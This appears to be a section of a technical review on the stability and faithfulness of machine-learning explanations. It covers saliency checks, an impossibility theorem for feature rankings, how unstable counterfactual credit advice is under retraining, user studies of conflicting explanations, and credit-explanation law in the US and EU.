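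A faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the heatmap should give the lake a score of zero both before and after the randomisation. In residual networks, some connections also carry information past the randomised layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed correlated with the original scores. When they replaced parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backprop predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did.

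The weight test, which checks whether a heatmap changes when the model's weights are randomized, is better as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing methods so that their heatmaps respond more to random weights, but a stronger response alone does not make a heatmap more faithful. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. Newer work, such as *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), still uses the test as a basic check.

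#### When good models name the same top feature

Agreement is harder to interpret when the method does depend on the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* starts with 85 models from six families and compares SHAP and LIME on those with a squared error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. With SHAP, two models had different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons. With LIME, this happened in 3% of comparisons for house prices and less than 0.1% for wine quality.

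LIME's agreement across models did not come with a lower faithfulness score than SHAP's. To measure faithfulness, the researchers changed each feature by a fixed amount and compared the effects on the prediction with the attributions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.71 for LIME and 0.63 for SHAP on the house data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data. The researchers leave open whether the models share a dominant feature or LIME makes different models look alike.

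When two models name different top features, each should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. With SHAP, this failed in 76% of such cases in the house data and 66% in the wine data. If the attributions were unrelated to the models' responses, the test would fail about 75% of the time, because it requires two independent conditions that would each hold half the time. At least by this test, many of the differences between SHAP explanations did not correspond to differences between the models.

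### The attribution impossibility theorem

Suppose an explanation method reports each model correctly. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that if two good models put a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it never places one feature above another when the model scores them the other way round.
- **Stable:** it is the same ranking for every model.
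- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Two models and two features are enough for the proof. Suppose the March and April models give these scores:

| | Credit use | Recent inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| April model | 0.24 | 0.31 |

A complete ranking must put one of the features first, and stability requires the same ranking for both models. Putting credit use first is unfaithful to the April model, where inquiries have the higher score, and putting inquiries first is unfaithful to the March model, where credit use has the higher score.

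Any two of faithfulness, stability and completeness are compatible. Each model's own ranking is faithful and complete, a ranking with a tie is faithful and stable, and an alphabetical ranking is stable and complete.

The paper's formal definition of faithfulness is stricter than the one above because it requires the ranking to reproduce every difference in a model's scores. Under that definition, a tie would be unfaithful to both models, and the contradiction would follow without requiring completeness. The weaker definition above matches how Caraker and colleagues measure unfaithfulness later in the paper, where they do not count a tie as an error because it gives no order.

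The theorem also sets a strict standard for stability, because it applies even if only one model disagrees. If 95% of retrained models rank credit use above inquiries, a fixed ranking in that order is correct for all of those models, which may be good enough for many purposes. The theorem also treats a reversal between scores of 0.31 and 0.30 the same as one between 0.9 and 0.1. Its practical importance therefore depends on how often models reverse a pair of features, and by how much.

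#### When opposite orders must occur

Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show when such models exist. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping their columns leaves all the statistical relationships unchanged. Take any good model $f$ that gives them different scores, and build a second model that swaps the two inputs before applying $f$:

$$f'(x_1, x_2) = f(x_2, x_1)$$

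The second model has the same expected error and the opposite scores. If the family of models allows such swaps, as linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks do, every good model in which one feature scores higher has an equally good counterpart in which the other does. If the training procedure is random and treats the features alike, it produces each ordering of the two features equally often. A fixed ordering is then correct for only half of the models.

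Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, so high correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order changed in only 2% of comparisons. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and none of the correlated pairs in that dataset was unstable.

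### How far one feature dominates

The size of the distortion depends on the kind of model. In boosted trees, the early accidents that DASH averages out give the feature chosen first a lasting advantage. Suppose two features have a correlation of $\rho$ and the first tree uses feature $j$. Once the model knows $j$, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance in feature $k$ is new information. Caraker and colleagues assume that the splits in $T$ trees divide in the same proportion:

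$$n_j = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_k = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad \frac{n_j}{n_k} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, feature $j$ gets about 84 splits and feature $k$ about 16. If attributions are proportional to the number of splits, $j$ looks 5.3 times as important as $k$, although the two are equally useful. At a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 2.8.

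Measured ratios are usually smaller at high correlations. The table gives the ratio of splits in boosted models with 100 trees, averaged over 30 seeds.

| Depth of each tree | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |

For trees with a single split, much of the gap between the predicted and measured ratios arises because one split only divides a feature into "high" and "low", which captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing $\rho^2$ with $0.6\rho^2$ in the formula to correct for this gives a ratio of 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. For deeper trees, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, so the formula predicts its size poorly.

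The mechanism itself has better support. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker and colleagues simulated five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. The leading feature's share of the importance grew as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees.

Lasso can produce a much larger distortion because the ratio between a feature it keeps and one it drops is infinite. Caraker and colleagues assume that Lasso always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group, but it can keep several when the correlation is moderate.

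Random forests have the opposite tendency because their trees do not depend on one another. If each of 100 trees picks one of two interchangeable features at random, a typical split is 55 to 45, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 trees, it is about 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. Two forests can still rank the features in opposite orders, but the difference between the two features' scores becomes negligible.

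Caraker and colleagues have no general formula for neural networks. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of networks. For boosted trees, the figure was 37% when the training and test data varied and 23% when both were held fixed. When they explained one network repeatedly with new random samples, only 11% of pairs changed order that often, so most of the instability came from the networks rather than the sampling.

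#### What the computer-checked proof covers

The paper comes with 305 theorems and lemmas verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The central theorem's only assumption is that good models with opposite orders exist, so it holds for any kind of model and any way of scoring features.

The ratio for boosted trees depends on axioms about how the splits divide and on the assumption that attributions are proportional to splits. Lean verifies that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them. On the breast cancer data, the SHAP importance per split varied between models by about 35% of its average for single-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues argue for the random forest result only informally, and did not verify it in Lean or test it on data.

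Using Lean, the researchers also found that two of their original axioms led to contradictions. They removed the contradictions by requiring that each feature come first equally often across the models.

### How common unstable pairs are and how to find them

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to estimate how often the problem arises. They trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each dataset and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least three of the 20 models reversed the majority's order for the same pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

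| Features in the dataset | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 35% |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 93% |
| 100 or more | 14 | 93% |

A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so part of the increase reflects the larger number of pairs. It can count as unstable even if its most important features always keep their order.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because a sample of 20 models often misses real instability. If 10% of all possible models reverse a pair, the survey detects it only 32% of the time. They also give the survey's power as 60%, which corresponds to a pair that 15% of models reverse. But the survey can also overcount, because a pair that only 5% of models reverse has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. If a dataset had 40 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would count as unstable 96% of the time. The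 true share of unstable datasets could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

In a simulation of a lender, 25 boosted models processed 10,000 applications with five correlated income features. The lender refused 6,602 applicants, and for 43% of them the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

#### A test for pairs of features

A lender can look for unstable pairs by training $M$ models and calculating the difference between the two features' scores in each. If $\bar D$ is the average difference and $s$ its standard deviation, the test statistic is

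$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Caraker and colleagues recommend starting with five models and treating the order as unreliable if $Z$ is below 1.96. Suppose five models give differences of 0.05, −0.03, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01 between credit use and inquiries. The average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so $Z$ is 0.63 and the lender should not rank either feature above the other.

A high $Z$ means that the average difference is probably not zero, but individual models may still order the pair differently. In the paper, the chance that one model reverses the average order is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $Z = 1.96$, this chance is 19% for five models and 35% for 25. A lender that plans to explain a single model should therefore also count how many of the models reverse the pair.

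Caraker and colleagues also offer a quicker check that compares how often the trees in a single model use each feature. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs, so a lender can trust a warning from this check more than the absence of one.

### What ties and conditional values change

The theorem does not rule out calling two features tied, because a tie gives no order that a model could contradict. The tie is true of every model if it means only that the models do not share an order for the two features. But if it means that the features matter equally, it can be badly wrong, as with a model that uses only one of two identical features.

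Averaging methods such as DASH produce equal scores only for features that are exactly interchangeable, and only if each comes first equally often. In practice the averages will differ slightly, so the lender needs a threshold for how small a difference counts as a tie. A pair whose difference is close to that threshold can be tied in one analysis and ranked in the next.

In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the order of a pair changed in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and 3.7% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. A method that did not rank pairs with overlapping confidence intervals reduced the rate of changes to 3.1%, but it ranked only about 55% of the pairs.

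Caraker and colleagues conclude that the only options are faithful rankings that change with the model and stable rankings with ties. They exclude explanations that give probabilities or ranges. For example, a lender could report that credit use ranks above inquiries in 70% of its retrained models. That would be true whichever of those models the lender used, and more informative than a tie.

How much the theorem matters also depends on the kind of Shapley value. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to conditional Shapley values if two features have equal effects and the same place in the causal structure. The proof requires a good model that gives the two features different conditional values. No such model exists for exact copies, because their conditional values are always equal.

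For features that are only similar, any reversals must be small if the models' outputs are close. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on realistic inputs, each conditional attribution differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ between them, so the gap between two features' attributions differs by at most $4\varepsilon$. The models can therefore rank two features in opposite orders only if the gap is at most $4\varepsilon$ in both models. For risk scores that always differ by at most 0.01, the gap can be at most 0.04.

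The paper's experiments used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, so they do not show how often the order of conditional values reverses. Their results are also inconsistent on how much two effects must differ for the order to be stable. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order reversed in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and in none in another.

### Where the theorem does not apply

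People who want each model explained as it is can accept the theorem without changing their position, because they do not ask for one ranking that fits every model. In their view, the applicant's letter can be faithful and complete in both March and April, even if its main reason changes. They can take the theorem as confirmation that a lender cannot promise the same reasons after every retraining unless it also controls what its models rely on.

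The theorem assumes that two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, so it does not apply if the models rely on the same features to the same degree. People who want consistent explanations can therefore try to train models that agree in this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. It notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set", and proposes constraining the set during training.

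The symmetry argument limits how such training can succeed. If the new procedure is still random and treats two interchangeable features alike, each feature will score higher in half of the runs where their scores differ. The developer can remove the difference, for example with a penalty on squared weights, which gives two identical measures of debt equal weights. The scores are then equal in every model, and an explanation that reports them as equal is accurate.

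Alternatively, the developer can deliberately favour one feature, for example by distilling each new model from the March model. If all of them then rely more on credit use than on inquiries, ranking the two features in that order would be faithful, stable and complete for those models, even if the March model relied more on credit use only by chance.

Penalties that compare a network only with itself may achieve neither result, so the theorem can still apply to networks trained with them.

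### Checking whether training changed the model or only its explanation

Training a model with a loss on its explanations can change the explanations without changing what the model relies on, because the loss rewards matching attributions however the model produces them. Caraker and colleagues cite a related finding by Slack and colleagues that SHAP explanations can be sensitive to adversarial changes to a classifier. Developers therefore need a check that does not rely on the explanation method used in the loss. Higher insertion scores after training are not enough, because the network has changed too.

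The simplest check is to change the inputs and record the effect, as *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* does. Changing the top-ranked feature should move the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one by the same amount. SHAP failed this check on 6% of the house data and 26% of the wine data. The paper also scores random attributions in the same way, to show what a meaningless explanation would get. Features with attributions near zero also need checking, because changing 26% to 33% of them, depending on the data and method, still noticeably moved the prediction or the explanation.

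Measuring the effects of features can distinguish real agreement between retrained networks from agreement in their explanations alone. Suppose training raises the rank correlation between two networks' attributions from 0.5 to 0.9. If the correlation between the measured effects of their features also rises to 0.9, the networks have become more alike. If it stays at 0.5, the training has mostly changed the explanations. Developers can also repeat the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues on the trained networks to check that the matching heatmaps still depend on what the networks learned.

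Hooker and colleagues proposed a check called ROAR to avoid testing a model on altered inputs unlike its training data. It removes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, retrains the model, and measures how far accuracy falls. By this measure, many popular explanation methods did no better than random scores.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that poor scores under ROAR (remove and retrain) are often the fault of the test, because a retrained model can use information that the original ignored. If a lender's model relies only on the bank's record of debt, removing that record and retraining would barely reduce accuracy, because the new model could use the credit bureau's copy. The original attribution would then look worthless even though it was faithful.

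ROAR also leaves features with large negative attributions in place, and these can still help to identify the class. For example, suppose a feature raises the network's score for "trout" by 1 and its scores for all the other classes by 2. The feature lowers the probability of "trout", so it gets a negative attribution, but a retrained network can still learn from it. In one test, removing the 90% of features with the largest attributions, regardless of sign, left accuracy six percentage points lower than removing 90% at random.

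Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain. If the explanation found what the model used, accuracy should stay high. A faster version retrains only the network's final classification layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training passes, which makes it about 100 times as fast. It also suits a network trained with a loss on its explanations, because the earlier layers stay fixed and retraining cannot change how they process the image.

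## Whether people are better served by one stable explanation or by seeing the disagreement

Developers can use checks like these to find out whether an explanation is accurate, but an accurate explanation can still be of little use to the person who receives it. A rejected applicant who spends months improving her finances needs advice that will still hold after the lender updates its model. A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction may instead want to know that the explanation differs for an equally accurate model.

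### Advice that fails after retraining

An attribution tells the applicant what counted against her, but not how much would have to change. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed application that the model would have accepted, such as "we would have approved you with $5,000 more income". The usual way to find one is to look for the smallest change that is enough. For an application $x$ and a model $F$, this is

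$$x_c = \underset{x' :\, F(x') = \text{approve}}{\arg\min}\ \|x - x'\|$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between the original application and the changed one.

A change just large enough for one model may be too small for the next. Suppose the applicant scores 5 on both credit use and recent inquiries, measured on a common scale, and the lender approves anyone with a risk of 4 or less. The March model computes risk as 0.6 times credit use plus 0.4 times inquiries, and the April model swaps the two weights. Both models give her a risk of 5. The smallest total change that satisfies the March model is to lower her credit use by 1.67. If she does this and reapplies in April, her risk is 4.33 and the lender refuses her again.

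In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured how often retraining a neural network invalidates its counterfactuals. For each of six datasets, they trained a network and generated counterfactuals from it. They then trained 100 more networks with new random seeds, and another 100 that each left out one training record. The invalidation rate is the share of retrained networks for which a counterfactual no longer gives the desired result.

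On Taiwanese credit data, the smallest-change advice failed for 78% of the networks trained with new seeds. The highest failure rate on any dataset was 94%, for seizure detection. When the starting weights stayed the same but one training record was left out, the advice failed for 30% of networks on the Taiwanese data and 41% on German Credit.

### Finding advice that lasts

Recommending a larger change provides a safety margin with a linear model, which has a single boundary between approval and refusal. A neural network can have several boundaries, so a larger change may move the applicant away from one and towards another. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer. In their experiments, the size of the change explained 17% of the variation in the invalidation rate on one dataset and at most 6% on the others.

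Their own method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for the application $x'$ with the highest value of

$$\int_0^1 \sigma(t x')\,dt$$

Here $\sigma$ is the network's predicted probability of approval, and $t x'$ moves in a straight line from an input of all zeros to $x'$. The software approximates the integral with ten points. Suppose two applications both end with a probability of 0.9. At four points along the line, the first has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the second has 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The averages are 0.325 and 0.65, so the search ranks the second higher. The first application's 0.9 depends on a steep rise just before the end, which retraining could easily shift.

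A theorem motivates this preference for confident predictions in places where the output changes slowly. It covers only retraining of the network's last layer and does not put an upper limit on the invalidation rate, so the experiments are the main evidence for the method. The table gives the invalidation rate with new seeds, then the size of the recommended change as a straight-line distance.

| Method | German Credit | Taiwanese credit | FICO home-equity loans |
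|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change | 56% / 1.33 | 78% / 1.56 | 43% / 0.24 |
| Smallest total change, then Stable Neighbor Search | 7% / 3.40 | 4% / 3.50 | 0% / 1.71 |
| Realistic applications only (Pawelczyk and colleagues' method) | 35% / 7.15 | 20% / 4.24 | 15% / 1.35 |

The search nearly eliminated failures, but applicants would have to make changes two to seven times as large. Some might give up on a target that the lender's next model would not have required. The search as defined also does not limit which features may change, so a lender would have to exclude advice such as getting older.

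A lender could instead test its advice on several retrained models and look for the smallest change that would be enough under all of them, or perhaps under 95 out of 100. In the two-model example, lowering credit use and inquiries by 1 each gives a risk of 4 in both March and April. The total change is 2 instead of 1.67, so the applicant does 20% more to satisfy both models. This protects her only against the kinds of retraining the lender tried, and new data could change the model in other ways. Black and colleagues did not test larger updates or new architectures. The lender could also promise to honour its advice for six months, which would move the risk of an update from the applicant to the lender.

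Advice can be stable even when attributions are not. For example, paying off the applicant's card debt satisfies both models because it lowers the measure of debt that each one uses. A search that ignores the link between the two measures would change only the bank's figure, which model A uses, and its advice would fail under model B. Pawelczyk and colleagues' method is designed to avoid such unrealistic combinations, which may be why its advice failed less often than the smallest change.

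### How practitioners deal with conflicting explanations

Seeing a disagreement helps only if people know what to do with it. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 25 people from universities and companies five pairs of explanations each. Each pair used two different methods to explain the same prediction by a neural network trained on COMPAS data. Participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers.

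When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring something like faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86% for people who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do is based on 12 of these 14 participants.

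People who choose the more intuitive explanation can miss a fault in the model, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on words like "Posting" and "Host". The study covers conflicts between explanation methods on one model, where a participant could reasonably ask which explanation was more faithful. When the explanations of two different models disagree, both may be faithful, each to its own model.

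### Showing people a second model's reasons

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested whether a second model's reasons stop people from following a wrong prediction. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the 1,600 reviews in the dataset came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers who had seen only a hotel's name and website wrote the other half.

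The main model, a linear support vector machine, was right about 87% of reviews, and a neural network was right about 79%. They gave opposite answers for 32 test reviews, from which the researchers chose 20. The main model was wrong about eight of these. LIME picked out the words that mattered most to each model. Every participant saw the same 20 reviews and the main model's predictions, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

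- the prediction alone;
- the prediction with the words that supported it highlighted;
- the same, plus the neural network's opposite prediction and its supporting words;
- the prediction with the main model's evidence on both sides highlighted.

The analysis included 178 people, about 45 per version. Overreliance was the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant accepted. It was significantly lower among people who saw the second model's prediction and reasons than among those who saw only the main model's supporting words (p < 0.001). It was also lower than among people who saw both sides of the main model's evidence (p = 0.009), so extra information alone does not explain the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions.

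The researchers later gave the reviews to 45 people without any AI help, who got 61% right. Their agreement with the main model was 0.12 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw one model's supporting words, but people who saw the second model's case agreed with the main model about as little as the unaided group did. One person who saw the second model's case said they consulted the AI briefly and then decided for themselves.

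Reingold and colleagues take the similar accuracy as a sign that people had not simply become too distrustful, but the study may have been too small to show this. Suppose people had accepted 70% of both the correct and the wrong predictions, and the second model led them to reject a fifth of those they had accepted. On average, they would reject 1.1 wrong predictions and 1.7 correct ones, lowering their accuracy by less than three percentage points. With 45 people per version, the study would probably miss a fall of that size.

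The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the second model's explanation from the effect of its prediction. No version showed the opposite prediction without highlighted words, so people might have become more careful just from learning that another model disagreed. The two models also differed in accuracy, and the neural network was right on only eight of these 20 reviews.

#### Creating a dissenting model

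Most predictions have no natural opponent, since the two models agreed on 90% of the test reviews. Reingold and colleagues therefore trained networks to disagree with the main model. One version of the loss rewards a new model $g$ for matching the true labels $y_i$ and also for matching the reverse of the main model's predictions, $\overline{f(x_i)}$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(g(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(g(x_i), \overline{f(x_i)}\big)$$

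Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 increased disagreement from 8.7% to 16.6% but lowered the new model's accuracy from 88.9% to 80.7%. To get a model that disagreed about a particular review, the researchers added that review, with the opposite label, to a small training set. With 320 training reviews, this produced the opposite prediction for 91% of reviews, and the new models were about 84% accurate.

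An opponent made this way can supply counterarguments, but its existence is little evidence that the prediction is doubtful, because the same procedure works for almost any review. The number of ordinarily trained models that disagree is a better guide to how far to trust a prediction, and selective ensembles use it to decide when to abstain. If the models agree on the prediction but their explanations differ, the reliability score $R(x)$ can indicate how unusual an explanation is.

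### What the law requires

US credit law requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to match the factors it scored. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, does not require those reasons to stay the same after the model is retrained. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Advice on how to get approved would go beyond these requirements.

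The interpretation allows some disagreement between methods. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose she is 15 points below average on credit use and 10 below on inquiries under the first method, but 18 and 25 points below under the second. Credit use then has the larger gap under the first method, and inquiries under the second. A letter can list both, since the interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons and states only that more than four are unlikely to help. The letter may therefore list the same reasons even if the order of the top features changes.

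Under the rule, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, including one on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but this left the rule in place. The agency also amended its credit regulation with effect from July 2026, but none of the three main changes described in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the reasons for refusal.

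Starting on 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). That would help an applicant who was refused because of a credit bureau's mistake, whether or not another model would have used the same record.

European Union data-protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such customers must receive a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that they can understand which of their data the assessment used and how. The ruling also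 points towards explaining the model that made the decision.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties for credit scoring do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, amended *Article 113* of the Act to delay the main requirements for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk system in a decision about them. The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, written before the amendment, gives August 2026 as the start date for this right. Because the amendment postpones the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, it is unclear whether applicants can use the right before December 2027.

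Some claims about unstable explanations go beyond these texts. Caraker and colleagues interpret the AI Act's transparency rules as requiring providers to disclose instability as a "known and foreseeable circumstance." They also call a compliance report that names income as the main reason for a refusal "a coin flip" if retraining could have produced a different reason. The coin flip describes how the lender came to have its model, but the report can still be accurate about that model, which is what the US rule requires.

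### Which users and decisions the evidence covers

The evidence for stable explanations concerns people who will act on advice and apply again. Because it comes from simulated retraining rather than from following real applicants, it shows how often advice would fail but not whether people could make the larger changes that stable advice requires. It supports keeping the advice stable across models, but not requiring identical attributions.

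The evidence for showing disagreement comes from members of the public judging hotel reviews. Reingold and colleagues considered a loan-default task but rejected it because two borrowers with the same features can have different outcomes, which leaves no objectively correct answer. They ruled out a medical task because participants would have needed expertise to understand the explanations. Their results may therefore not apply to loan officers or doctors, who know more about their subject but may have less time to compare two explanations.

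Data scientists may use disagreement to choose between models rather than to judge one case. Krishna and colleagues studied data scientists, but asked them about different explanations of a single network. None of these user studies tested a case like that of the applicant with two letters, where the models make the same decision for different reasons.
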